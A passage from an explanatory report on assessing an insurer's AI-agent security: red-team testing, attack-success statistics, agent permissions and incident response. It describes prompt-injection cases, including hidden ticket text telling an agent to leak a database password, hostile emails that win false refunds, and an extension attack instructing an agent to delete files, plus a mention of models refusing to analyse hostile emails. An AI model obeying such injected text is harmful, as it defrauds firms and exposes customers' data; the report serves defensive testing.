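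The testers also need a way to tell whether each attack worked. In one of the OWASP AI Exchange's examples, a support ticket contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to fetch the main database password and put it in the agent's answer. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the password tool and then any tool that sends data outside. The insurer's testers should likewise check both the payment system and the agent's reply. Some harmful replies match no simple pattern, so a person or another model has to judge them.

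The attacks should take the same route as real ones and meet the same filters. The route can make a large difference. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a 2025 public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. A tester who only types into a chat window could therefore badly underestimate the risk from the insurer's mailbox.

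Testers of an agent should also send false requests straight to the refund tool, bypassing the model, to check whether the tool itself refuses them. If only the model's instructions forbid a payment, a successful injection can remove that protection. Testers should also spread an attack over several emails, since an agent that resists the first may follow a later one. The OWASP AI Exchange treats human approval as another target. At the insurer, a tester could check whether an urgent tone persuades a clerk to approve a refund above $50.

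The final report should give the steps to reproduce each finding, how often the attack worked, and every untested threat category. The exercise should also include harmless emails, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass all the attack tests.

### How it differs from a penetration test

In an ordinary penetration test, specialists look for a way into a firm's software, networks and accounts. A flaw they find usually lets them in every time until someone fixes it. A language model may ignore malicious instructions in an email nine times and follow them the tenth, so a single test result is weak evidence. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that test suites built for deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, fail when applied to AI.

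CISA's *AI Red Teaming* instead emphasises the continuity between the two kinds of testing. The agency accepts that the tools differ but wants firms to manage AI testing as part of software testing. Both positions make sense for the insurer, which needs both kinds of test. A penetration tester could find the shared staff login without writing a prompt, but might never try putting a false approval in an email.

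### The SANS ladder

Question 4 of the SANS Institute's questionnaire covers adversarial testing. The last column gives examples of how each score might look at the insurer.

| Score | SANS description | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | No AI-specific testing | Staff check only that the agent answers customers correctly |
| 2 | Standard penetration tests include AI systems but do not test them deeply | A yearly test covers the agent's server and logins, with a few hostile prompts |
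| 3 | Basic adversarial emulation, with defences mapped to MITRE ATLAS techniques | Staff act out the false refund approval and record which control should stop each step |
| 4 | A dedicated AI red-team programme, automated tests in the release pipeline, and full kill-chain ATLAS coverage | Software attacks each new version of the agent before release |
| 5 | Continuous adversarial validation and autonomous detection of novel techniques | Software attacks the agent all the time and finds methods that nobody had listed |

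Emulation means copying the steps of known attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe MITRE playbooks for emulating prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with a choice of model. A firm could use one of these for its first exercise and then adapt the attacks to its own tools.

The ladder describes how a firm organises its testing but not what the tests find. A firm could score 4 even if its red team obtains a refund every week, provided the programme and the automated tests exist. An assessor should read the latest findings and check whether anyone fixed the problems. SANS also sets no frequency for a 2 or a 3, so a firm could claim a 3 with one well-documented exercise from two years ago.

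A score of 4 comes closer to setting a schedule, because a release pipeline runs its tests whenever developers release a new version. But a supplier can update a hosted model without any release by the insurer, so the insurer would need a separate trigger to run the tests after such an update.

A 5 is hard to verify. The assessor could ask for a technique that the firm's software found before it appeared in ATLAS.

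Question 10 of the questionnaire covers suppliers' tests separately. A firm scores 3 if it requires adversarial test results when it buys AI products. The insurer should ask its model provider for these results, but the provider hasn't tested the model with the insurer's refund tool and staff login.

### What AISMM and AIMA require

AISMM has no category for red-teaming, so a firm has to look in the AI Controls Matrix for more detail. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines, auditors check that independent audits of application controls take place at least every 12 months, and look for records of "red teaming or penetration testing" by independent specialists. Because of the "or", a firm might satisfy an auditor with an ordinary penetration test that never tried a prompt injection. The Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* are a little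 more demanding, telling firms to use assessors with AI expertise who are independent of the people who build and run the system, and to include adversarial testing "where applicable".

AIMA covers testing more explicitly, in its Verification domain. For the insurer, security testing would include sending the agent hostile emails, and requirement-based testing would include checking that it cannot pay more than $50 without approval. AIMA's top level requires an integrated process, so a firm gets more credit for testing regularly than for one impressive exercise.

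SANS is the most specific about attacks on AI, and the Alliance's matrix is the most specific about tester independence and dates. AIMA separates testing a control from looking for new weaknesses. A firm that used only the SANS scale could score 4 even if its testers reported to the agent's developers.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the insurer's testers send 300 hostile emails through the whole system and no refund goes out. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher.

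If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 300 attempts, it is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives a quick approximation, here 1%.

An attacker can send many emails. If each one has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

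| Attempts, none successful | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |

The last column is a pessimistic case, since the true rate may be far below the bound. But a firm that wants to be 95% sure that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is below 10% needs about 2,850 attempts without a success, which is a lot of emails for two people to write by hand.

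Real attacks also break the assumptions behind the table. If the testers wrote ten emails and sent each one 30 times, they have good evidence about those ten emails but little about any others. Treating the exercise as ten attempts instead of 300 would raise the upper bound from 1% to 26%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Broomfield and colleagues that a model can be safe on one prompt and unsafe on another with the same meaning but a different structure. Sending more copies of the same email doesn't test for this.

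Attackers also learn from their failures, and one who works out how to pass the insurer's filter faces the model alone. The filter missed 12% of hostile emails in its own test, so perhaps 36 of the 300 emails reached the model. The other 264 tested only the filter. Those 36 attempts give an upper bound of 8% on the success rate of emails that pass the filter. At that rate, 20 such emails would have an 81% chance of at least one success.

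Repeated attempts also had a large effect in the public competition. Using a subset of its attacks, attackers could trigger nearly 100% of the targeted behaviours in most models within ten queries. Those models date from 2025 and the best current ones resist far better, but the result of one attempt is still a poor guide to how well a model resists a persistent attacker.

### Automated and human testers

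Software can make thousands of attack attempts, which increases the sample size. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which proposes an agent that runs red-team exercises, cites a 2025 study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants in 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The gap may partly reflect who chose to automate and on which challenges. The paper also cites AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges on which leading models in 2025 solved up to 61%. On difficult tasks, the models were over 5,000 times as efficient as human operators.

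It is difficult to compare human and automated red-teaming fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks that adapt to defences, compared people with an automated search on 29 scenarios and counted a human success if any participant succeeded. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, whereas the search had one run with no restarts. The paper acknowledges this imbalance, and also that people put more effort into some scenarios than others. A firm with two testers shouldn't expect to match the combined results of so many people.

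People can also notice what the software wasn't set up to look for. An automated tester that tries to get refunds from the insurer might never check whether a clerk under pressure would approve one.

Automated testers can give different results on the same target. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran AI attackers 400 times against one vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite achieved full exploitation in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, so a single GPT-4o-mini run would have missed the full exploit 44% of the time, and three independent runs would all have missed it about 9% of the time. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different attack paths in 100 runs, which makes it more useful for finding many ways in, while Gemini Flash-Lite never reused stolen passwords. The target was conventional software, so the percentages don't carry over to prompt injection,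 but it is unwise to run an automated test only once in either case.

Testers' instructions also affect the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then wrote 45 sets of instructions based on five real ones and had one AI attacker use them against five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Attacks also succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%), and less often with medium-length instructions than with short or long ones.

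Feffer and colleagues estimated that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The effects of examples and definitions are less certain, because only some of the five original instructions included them, and other differences between those instructions could explain the results. The attacks all aimed to produce harmful text, and the attacker was always a model. Even so, a firm could lower its measured attack success rate by rewriting the testers' instructions, without changing its AI.

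For these reasons, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't meaningfully comparable. An assessor should ask for the testers' instructions along with the rate. A firm tracking its own progress should keep the instructions, attacks and judging method the same across exercises, and report results from new attacks separately.

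### When to test again

Published advice on frequency ranges from yearly to every release.

| Source | When to test or review |
|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, AI Controls Matrix | Independent audit at least every 12 months, and again after significant changes |
| Cloud Security Alliance, AISMM | Yearly reassessment of the programme, with quarterly check-ins on the most urgent gaps at larger or higher-risk firms |
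| OWASP AI Exchange | Regularly, and at least before deployment |
| Srivastava and colleagues | In cycles, especially when the application's structure changes |
| SANS Institute, score of 4 | Automated tests in the release pipeline |

The best argument for testing after every change is that a result applies only to the system the testers attacked. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. If the supplier then replaces the model, the insurer's 300 failed attacks are evidence only about the old agent. The new model may well be safer, but the insurer wouldn't know without retesting. Mogull says providers ship new versions and capabilities what feels like every week, so a yearly exercise could be out of date for most of the year.

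The main objection to frequent red-teaming is cost. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red-teaming as slow and expensive because it takes skilled people and extensive planning. If the insurer had to hire specialists whenever someone edited a sentence in the agent's instructions, it would stop editing the instructions or stop testing the agent.

Matching the size of the test to the change avoids most of this cost. A prompt edit or model update can trigger an automated run of stored attacks, each with its own check for success. Even a run of 30 emails would catch a rise to a 10% success rate about 96% of the time, although it would miss a 3% rate 40% of the time. A new tool or data source needs new attacks written by people, since testers wrote the stored ones before it existed. Independent specialists can examine the whole agent once a year.

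If the true attack success rate is 0.2%, an automated run of 300 attempts will produce at least one success about 45% of the time. The team should investigate every success, but one success after an update doesn't prove that the update made the agent worse.

The insurer can also reduce surprise changes through version pinning, which AISMM includes in its Model Security category. Pinning fixes the exact version of the model that a system uses, so if the supplier offers it, the insurer can test a new version before switching.

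### Why the insurer scores 3

Suppose that twice a year, two of the insurer's security staff attack a copy of the support agent that has the same settings as the live one. They act out the chain from the false approval to the refund, and they have mapped eight ATLAS techniques to the controls that should stop each one. They kept the 300 emails from their latest exercise, along with the results and a list of repairs. This fits the SANS description of a 3, and because they kept records, the limit of 2 for undocumented claims doesn't apply. It also meets the testing part of the Stage 3 target that Cochran recommends for most firms with customer-facing AI.

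A 4 would be too high. The two employees have other jobs, so the insurer has no dedicated red-team programme. Staff repeat the filter test after each change to the agent, but they start it manually, and it doesn't cover what the agent does with an email that gets past the filter. Only three of the eight techniques have a tested control.

The easiest improvement would be to run the 300 stored emails automatically before each release and whenever the supplier changes the model. The next exercise should also start with a tester who already has the password to the staff login. Every test so far has begun with a stranger's email, so the results don't show how much damage someone could do with the agent's account.

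## How are agent permissions scored?

About one in eight hostile emails gets past the insurer's filter, and the harm it can do depends on what the support agent's login permits. The insurer scores 1 for agent permissions, its lowest score in any domain.

### What a firm can limit

A person's permissions mostly depend on their job and account. An agent needs more kinds of limits because it may call any of its tools at any time and in any order.

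| Limit | What an assessor checks | The insurer's support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the logs distinguish the agent from people and other programs | They do not |
| Credentials | Who else holds the agent's password or key, and how long it works | Support staff use the same login every day |
| Tools | Which programs the agent can call, and with what details | Three tools, one of which can pay any account |
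| Data | Which records the agent can open for a given task | Every file in the store |
| Spending and rate | The most the agent can pay in one action, an hour or a day | $50 per refund, with no limit on the number |
| Delegation | Whether the agent can pass its powers to another agent | No other agent to pass them to |
| Human approval | Which actions wait for a person | Refunds above $50 |

An agent's identity comes first because the other limits apply to that identity. If the insurer restricted the login its agent shares with clerks to what the agent needs, the clerks could no longer do their jobs. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also treats agents as separate identities.

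Delegation would matter if the insurer added a second agent, for example to look up medical files. The support agent might then use that agent to get files it could not open itself. AI-ZTMM, a zero-trust maturity model for agents by Mok and colleagues, includes a function to guard against this. It limits how many times agents can pass on a permission and how long the permission lasts, and it bars agents from handing over more than they hold.

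### When every access check passes

An access check decides whether an account may use a resource. When the false refund approval fools the agent, the payment system checks that the login is valid, that the account may issue refunds and that the amount is within $50. Every check passes, so the system sends the money to a stranger. An August 2026 vendor article for the Cloud Security Alliance describes a similar failure, in which a support agent obeys text hidden in a ticket. No access check fails there either, because the agent's credentials permit the lookup that the attacker wants.

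*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes moving the permission check from data reads to tool calls. For each call, software decides whether to allow it, deny it or send it for review, and records the decision. *AgentTrust* (2026) also checks every action before it runs, because a single tool call can delete a filesystem or send secrets to an attacker.

At the insurer, such a check could compare each refund request with the billing records. The software pays if the records show a double charge and the request names the account that the premiums come from. If the records show no double charge, a clerk reviews the request, and if the account is unknown, the software refuses it. The wording of a hostile email can't change the outcome, because the attacker does not control the billing records.

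According to *AgentTrust*, fixed rules are fast, cheap and easy to audit, but adding more cannot remove their basic limitations. The insurer would run into one of these if a customer asked for a $30 refund because of poor service, since no billing record could confirm or refute the claim.

### The SANS ladder

Question 3 of the SANS questionnaire covers agents' identities and access. The first two columns summarise the SANS Institute's descriptions, and the last column gives examples for the insurer.

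| Score | SANS description | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Agents share or reuse the credentials of people or other programs, with no limits on access | The agent uses the staff login |
| 2 | Some agents have their own credentials, but the firm limits their access inconsistently | The agent gets its own login, with a copy of the staff permissions |
| 3 | Every agent has its own identity, limited access and a documented human owner | The new login covers only the agent's task, and the head of customer support is on record as its owner |
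| 4 | A formal lifecycle for non-human identities, with automatic replacement and removal of credentials | Software changes the agent's password every week and deletes the login when the agent retires |
| 5 | Zero trust extends to agents, with permissions that depend on context and exist only when needed | The login opens one customer's file while the agent answers that customer, then loses access |

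The step to 4 deals with problems that human accounts rarely have. A program can't confirm a login on a phone, so only secrecy protects a password that never changes. According to the vendor's article for the Cloud Security Alliance, nobody offboards an agent, so it can keep its access long after anyone needs it. In many enterprises, non-human identities outnumber human ones by more than 50 to 1, too many for people to review every quarter.

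The just-in-time permissions that score 5 already exist in commercial products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes agents that run under one "execution role", whose permissions apply to everything the agent does. An agent can also obtain temporary credentials that narrow those permissions. These credentials limit an attacker only if the agent cannot fall back on the broader role. If the model chooses which credentials to request, a hostile email could influence the choice, so ordinary software should request them based on the customer's verified identity.

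### What AISMM covers

AISMM puts agents' identities in its Identity and Access Management (IAM) category. The topics in that category, as the Cloud Security Alliance describes them, only partly match the SANS ladder.

| Subject in AISMM's IAM category | Where SANS covers it |
|---|---|
| People's access to AI services | Not in question 3 |
| Identities for agents and their tools | Scores 2 and 3 |
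| Scope of what an agent may do | Score 3, and in finer detail at 5 |
| Chains of delegation | Question 14, on tracing an agent's action back to a person's authorisation |
| Lifecycle of credentials | Score 4 |

AISMM has its own control objectives for each level, so a firm at AISMM Level 3 won't necessarily score 3 with SANS. Outside IAM, Application Security covers limits on tools, and Organization Management covers isolation that keeps damage from spreading.

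None of Question 3's descriptions mention spending or rate limits, and neither does the Alliance's summary of the IAM category. If the insurer capped the number of refunds its agent could issue per hour, its SANS score would stay at 1, even though the cap would prevent most of the loss calculated below.

### Action Space and risk factors

Mok and colleagues give firms a method for deciding which actions need a limit. An agent's Action Space is the range of actions it can choose or carry out. Because an agent can combine tools in unplanned ways, they don't assume that a firm can list every action in advance. The firm sorts the actions it has identified into three categories: permitted actions, which need no approval; conditional actions, which need approval or must meet some other condition; and prohibited actions.

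The firm sorts an action by rating it High, Moderate or Low on seven Action Risk Factors. The ratings below for the insurer's refund are illustrative.

| Factor | What counts as High | A $50 refund through the staff login |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action | High: a stranger can withdraw the money at once |
| Real-time impact | Something outside changes within seconds | High: the payment leaves immediately |
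| Data sensitivity | The action handles personal, credential or regulated data | High: the request contains a name and bank details |
| External communication | Data or commands go to an outside destination the firm does not control | Moderate: the command goes to an approved payment system |
| Privilege level | The action needs administrative powers | Moderate: the tool can pay but cannot change accounts |
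| Autonomy level | Nobody confirms the action first | High: refunds up to $50 need no approval |
| Impact scope | The action affects the whole organisation, its customers or critical systems | Low: one payment |

An action is high-risk if at least two factors are High, or if one is High and the action meets a critical condition the firm set in advance. The refund has four High factors, and Mok and colleagues give autonomous payment approval as an example of a high-risk action. A high-risk action becomes conditional if controls could reduce its risk to a level the firm accepts, and prohibited if they could not. Law, safety requirements or company policy can prohibit an action whatever its ratings.

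Mok and colleagues avoid adding up the ratings because a total could hide a dangerous combination. They call the threshold of two an operational rule. They refined it with their expert panel and did not derive it from the literature.

The threshold for high-risk actions is low for an agent that handles personal data. When the support agent opens a customer's file to answer a question, data sensitivity and autonomy are both High, so even this routine step is high-risk. The agent would be useless if a clerk had to approve every conditional action. But conditions can also be automatic, such as checks on the details of a request or an isolated environment, and the insurer would have to rely mostly on these.

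The method could mislead an assessor in two ways. An action counts as conditional when controls could make it acceptable, even if the firm hasn't installed them, so a "conditional" label in the firm's list doesn't show that a control is in place. The factors also rate each action separately, so nine hundred refunds in a row would each have a Low impact scope. AI-ZTMM's separate function for limiting how often an agent makes calls is therefore important here.

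Sorting actions affects a firm's level in AI-ZTMM too, because the Advanced level requires a firm to classify the risk of its agents' actions.

### OWASP's adoption grid

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a June 2026 report, includes an Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model that starts from the kind of agent a firm runs. The firm places each agent on two scales. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one describes what the firm has deployed.

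| Tier | Kind of deployment |
|---|---|
| AT0 Shadow AI | Staff adopt AI tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 Vendor-embedded assistant | The vendor controls the assistant, and the firm only uses it |
| AT2 Platform-integrated | An AI platform works with the firm's data but cannot run arbitrary code |
| AT3 Citizen-developer agent | Staff set up an agent without writing code, and it acts on real company data |
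| AT4 Code-executing agent | The agent writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges |
| AT5 Custom in-house agent | The firm built the agent and controls its identity, tools and boundaries |

The other scale describes governance.

| Level | Governance |
|---|---|
| 0 Unaware and ad hoc | No policies for agents, little logging, and the ordinary IT process for incidents |
| 1 Experimentation without guardrails | Pilots without set limits on autonomy or rules for escalation, and occasional red-teaming |
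| 2 Policy-defined, human-in-the-loop | Formal policies, a named owner, human decisions where the impact is high, and periodic monitoring |
| 3 Integrated, continuous oversight | Real-time monitoring, a means of pausing agents, and policies that software enforces |

Accounts differ on whether there are six tiers or nine. Infosecurity Magazine lists the six above, and Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* also ends the scale at AT5. But the magazine adds that the scale extends to multi-agent and federated systems, which none of the six tiers describes. The list of six is therefore probably incomplete, and nine tiers would leave room for these larger systems. A firm with several cooperating agents should take its tier from OWASP's report.

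Each combination of tier and level is a cell in a grid. In green cells, governance matches the deployment. In yellow cells, security and governance teams may not see everything the agents do. In red cells, the firm has deployed an agent without the governance it needs. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who presented the model, advised firms not to "operate in the red cells". A firm can leave a red cell by adding controls designed for agents or by cutting the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. The added controls include live monitoring for unusual behaviour, short-lived credentials and ways to contain an agent immediately, since agents work faster than staff can follow.

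The insurer built its support agent, so the agent is at AT5, the most demanding of the six kinds of deployment. The agent's governance is somewhere between Levels 1 and 2. A person approves larger refunds and staff keep logs, but nobody has decided what the agent's account should be able to reach. An AT5 agent with governance no better than the middle of the scale is unlikely to get a green cell.

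One weakness of the grid is that its tiers describe how a firm obtained an agent and what technology the agent uses, not how much harm it could do. The insurer's agent would be at AT5 even if it could only tell customers the office hours, so removing its refund tool, the kind of cut OWASP recommends, would not change its tier.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, includes a scale that would reflect the cut in permissions. It compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a task but still need approval for it. An assessor first rates what the agent can do, from C1 to C5, which sets the highest level of autonomy the firm may consider. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the assessor considers lower levels of autonomy, on a scale that runs from A5 down to A1. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the firm must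 redesign the application.

At A3, the agent acts under supervision, and each action must have human approval, be reversible or come with a way to reduce the harm. At A4, people set goals and limits beforehand but do not approve each step, and some actions may be irreversible. The insurer's small refunds resemble A4. They would fit A3 if the agent could pay only the account that the premiums come from, because the insurer could then recover a mistaken refund through the next premium. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. This is one company's view, but it suggests that the insurer has given a fairly simple agent an unusual amount of freedom.

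### The insurer's blast radius

The blast radius is the most damage a compromised component could do before someone stops it. Suppose an attacker controls the support agent, which can issue 20 refunds a minute, and staff take 45 minutes to stop it. At $50 each, the 20 × 45 = 900 refunds would cost the insurer $45,000. A cap of 100 refunds an hour would limit the loss to $5,000, which the attacker would reach after five minutes.

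This sum is calculated as if the filter has failed, so the filter's quality doesn't affect it. One email could be enough if it told the agent to repeat the refund.

| Limit on refunds | Time until staff stop the agent | Refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 minutes | 900 | $45,000 |
| None | 10 minutes | 200 | $10,000 |
| 100 an hour | 45 minutes | 100 | $5,000 |
| 100 an hour | 8 hours | 800 | $40,000 |
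| 100 an hour and 200 a day | 8 hours | 200 | $10,000 |

The fourth row shows that an hourly cap mainly slows losses. An attack that nobody notices overnight would cost almost as much as a 45-minute attack without a cap, so the insurer also needs a daily limit.

If the software restarts its hourly refund count on the hour, an attack that begins at 10:50 can pay out 100 refunds before 11:00 and 100 just after, doubling the loss to $10,000. Counting the refunds in the previous 60 minutes avoids this. The cap should also leave room for a busy day, because genuine refunds count toward it, and real customers have to wait once an attacker has used it up.

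The potential damage goes beyond refunds. If the agent can open one file a second, an attacker could read 2,700 customers' files in 45 minutes, and a limit on refunds would not prevent it.

A July 2025 attack shows how much excessive permissions can put at risk. An attacker used an overly broad access token to add malicious code to an extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. The extension had about 960,000 installations. The code instructed the assistant's agent to delete local files and cloud resources without human confirmation. The token's scope and the agent's permissions would not have prevented the deletions, but, as Mok and colleagues recount, a syntax error did.

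### From 1 to 3

The insurer's agent fits the lowest SANS description because it reuses a human login. The assessor scored it 1 rather than 0 because its refund limit and short list of tools provide some protection. The cheapest way to raise the score to 3 takes four steps. The amounts are based on staff taking 45 minutes to stop the attack.

| Step | Most that could reach a stranger's account | Score |
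|---|---|---|
| Today | $45,000 | 1 |
| Cap refunds at 100 an hour | $5,000 | 1 |
| Give the agent its own login, with the same access | $5,000 | 2 |
| Let the agent pay only the account the premiums come from, and open only that customer's file | $0 | 2 |
| Record an owner and document the limits | $0 | 3 |

The first step removes eight-ninths of the possible loss but leaves the score unchanged. The score improves only at the next step, which does not reduce the loss further. When a firm moves from 1 to 2, an assessor should therefore ask for the blast radius before and after.

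When the agent gets its own login, the insurer should also change the staff password, because anyone who has seen the agent's settings may know it. The $0 holds only if the agent cannot change the account on file. Even then, a stranger who convincingly impersonates a policyholder could obtain that person's file.

A score of 3 doesn't require automatic password changes or just-in-time permissions, which belong to scores of 4 and 5. On the firm-wide questionnaire, however, every other agent the insurer runs must meet the same conditions. The SANS Institute (2026) says that firms often give agents real authority in live systems without assigning them an owner or an identity, so finding the insurer's other agents may take longer than fixing this one. A 3 for permissions would raise the insurer's plain mean from 3.0 to 3.4 and its lowest domain score from 1 to 3.

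### What tight limits cost

Tight limits make an agent less useful. If the support agent can open only one customer's file, it can't help a broker who writes about 12 clients, or a couple with separate policies. Staff then ask for exceptions, and someone may restore the broad access to stop the complaints. John Sotiropoulos of OWASP's GenAI Security Project told Infosecurity Magazine that "people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability". Clerks who find the official agent useless may paste customers' letters into a public chatbot, which would be AT0 on OWASP's grid.

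Human approval lets the agent keep its powers while a person checks for mistakes, but it takes time. If the insurer pays 300 refunds a day and a clerk needs two minutes to approve each one, approving them all takes ten hours. During an attack at 20 refunds a minute, 40 clerks would have to work at once to keep up.

Clerks who approve hundreds of correct requests may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Mok and colleagues make preventing it one of their 31 requirements, but they give no figures for how quickly attention declines. An insurer would have to measure this itself, for example by adding a few false requests to the queue and counting how many the clerks approve. Clerks should also see the original email and the destination account, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's false claims.

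It is better to reserve approval for requests that no rule can decide. If the billing check described above settled 80% of the 300 refunds, clerks would have 60 left, or two hours' work. Zheng and colleagues' A3 level allows this because it accepts reversible actions without approval.

A firm can also begin with tight limits and loosen them as evidence accumulates. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* treats agents as digital employees who gain autonomy in stages as they show they can be trusted. The insurer could have clerks review every refund for a month, compare their decisions with the rules, and then automate the kinds of refund where the clerks and the rules always agreed. A month without problems would show that the rules work for ordinary customers, but it would be little evidence that they can stop an attacker, so the caps should stay in place after the clerks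 stop reviewing.

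## How is incident response scored?

The insurer scores 3 for incident response. Its ordinary plan for ransomware or a stolen laptop would help with only part of the response to an attack on the support agent.

An attack on an agent can leave none of the usual traces. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article by Deloitte consultants for the Cloud Security Alliance, points out that the attack need not involve malware, a stolen password or a network intrusion. When a hostile email gets the agent to pay $50, the insurer's network logs show an ordinary successful request.

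The cause is also hard to reproduce. If the email works on one attempt in ten, an investigator who sends it 20 more times has a 12% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the provider has replaced the model since the attack, the test shows little about what happened.

An error and an attack can also look alike. A refund to the wrong account might come from a hostile email or from an agent that misread a policy number. Security staff would handle an attack and developers would handle an error, so each team may leave the case to the other. Until one of them acts, the agent can repeat the mistake 20 times a minute.

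### The stages of a response

Detection depends on what the firm has logged. Meghnagi and colleagues require the firm to log at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. These logs contain personal data, so the firm has to restrict who can read them and how long it keeps them. Staff or software can search the logs for suspicious patterns, such as a series of blocked requests followed by one that succeeds. At the insurer, an alert on the number of refunds per hour would also catch attacks that the email filter missed.

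Containment limits the damage. Shutting down the support agent is the safest choice, but customers would have to wait for a clerk. RockCyber, a consultancy, lists milder steps, including restricting certain users, frequency of use and individual features. The insurer could switch off the refund tool and let the agent keep answering questions. RockCyber stresses that the firm must authorise these steps in advance so that staff don't have to hold a meeting during an attack. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, recommends a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without stopping the business and the consequences of doing nothing.

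Revoking the agent's credentials is a stronger step than stopping the agent, because an attacker who has copied a password can keep using it after the agent stops. Staff need a list of these credentials beforehand.

Investigators reconstruct events from the logs because rerunning the attack is unreliable. They also have to establish what the attacker could have reached, including which files the agent could open and which other systems trusted its output. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a leading AI model's safety rules may make it refuse to analyse the hostile emails, so they recommend having another model ready in an isolated environment.

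Recovery may involve new instructions, stricter guardrails, narrower access or a different model. Any of these can change how the agent behaves elsewhere, so the firm should rerun its stored attacks and some ordinary requests before putting the agent back into use. The insurer can reuse the 300 hostile emails from its red-team exercise. It should also search customers' files for text that the attacker got the agent to save, because restarting the agent would not remove that text.

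The last stage is notification, in which the firm tells customers, regulators and anyone else affected.

### What the models require

Question 14 of the SANS questionnaire, on incident response, is whether a firm can produce an audit trail that proves the chain of authority from a person's authorisation to the agent's action. The first two columns below summarise the SANS Institute's descriptions, and the last gives examples for the insurer.

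| Score | SANS description | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | No AI-specific incident response, and unclear ownership | A clerk notices odd refunds and does not know whom to tell |
| 2 | The general incident process applies to AI, without AI-specific procedures | Staff follow a plan that tells them to disconnect the infected computer |
| 3 | AI-specific procedures, structured logs with trace identifiers across agent steps and tool calls, and a defined split between security and reliability teams | One identifier links an email to the agent's searches, its refund request and its reply |
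| 4 | Records that explain the agent's decisions, and tracked times for detection and response | Each refund has a record of the billing data behind it, and the board sees the times every quarter |
| 5 | Continuous learning from incidents feeds adaptive defences | Each new attack quickly becomes a test and a change to the filter |

A trace identifier is a label that stays with a task from beginning to end. Without one, an investigator may have no reliable way to match thousands of emails to hundreds of refunds.

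In the records required for a 4, the email, the data the agent retrieved and the exact tool call are better evidence of why a refund was made than the model's own explanation. That explanation may not match what caused the decision.

AISMM has a separate Incident Response category. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for playbooks (step-by-step instructions for a particular kind of incident) on prompt injection, agent compromise, model abuse, and data theft through AI systems. It also expects threat intelligence to inform them, so a firm should revise them when new attacks appear. A firm with only a ransomware playbook would stay at Level 1.

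Ready-made playbooks can save work. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* lists several, including playbooks for poisoned training data, prompt injection and attacks on an agent's memory. The insurer would still need to add its own details, such as who may switch off the refund tool. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend linking each containment step to a MITRE ATLAS scenario and a named owner.

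### Measuring detection and response

Mean time to detect is the average time from the start of an incident until the firm notices it. Mean time to respond is the average time from detection until the firm contains the incident. Some firms measure until full recovery instead, and SANS does not define mean time to respond in its questionnaire, so a firm should state which version it uses.

The insurer's staff need 45 minutes to stop the agent, which could mean 30 minutes to notice the attack and 15 to act. In that case, the insurer would pay out two-thirds of the stolen refunds before anyone noticed, and a better alert would help more than a faster off switch.

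Averages can mislead when incidents are few. Suppose a firm detects four incidents after 30 minutes each and a fifth after 54 days. Its mean time to detect is 10.8 days, but its median is 30 minutes. Before it discovered the fifth incident, its mean was also 30 minutes, so a firm that misses attacks can report excellent figures. An assessor should ask how long each incident took to detect and how the firm learned of it.

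### When a written plan counts as evidence

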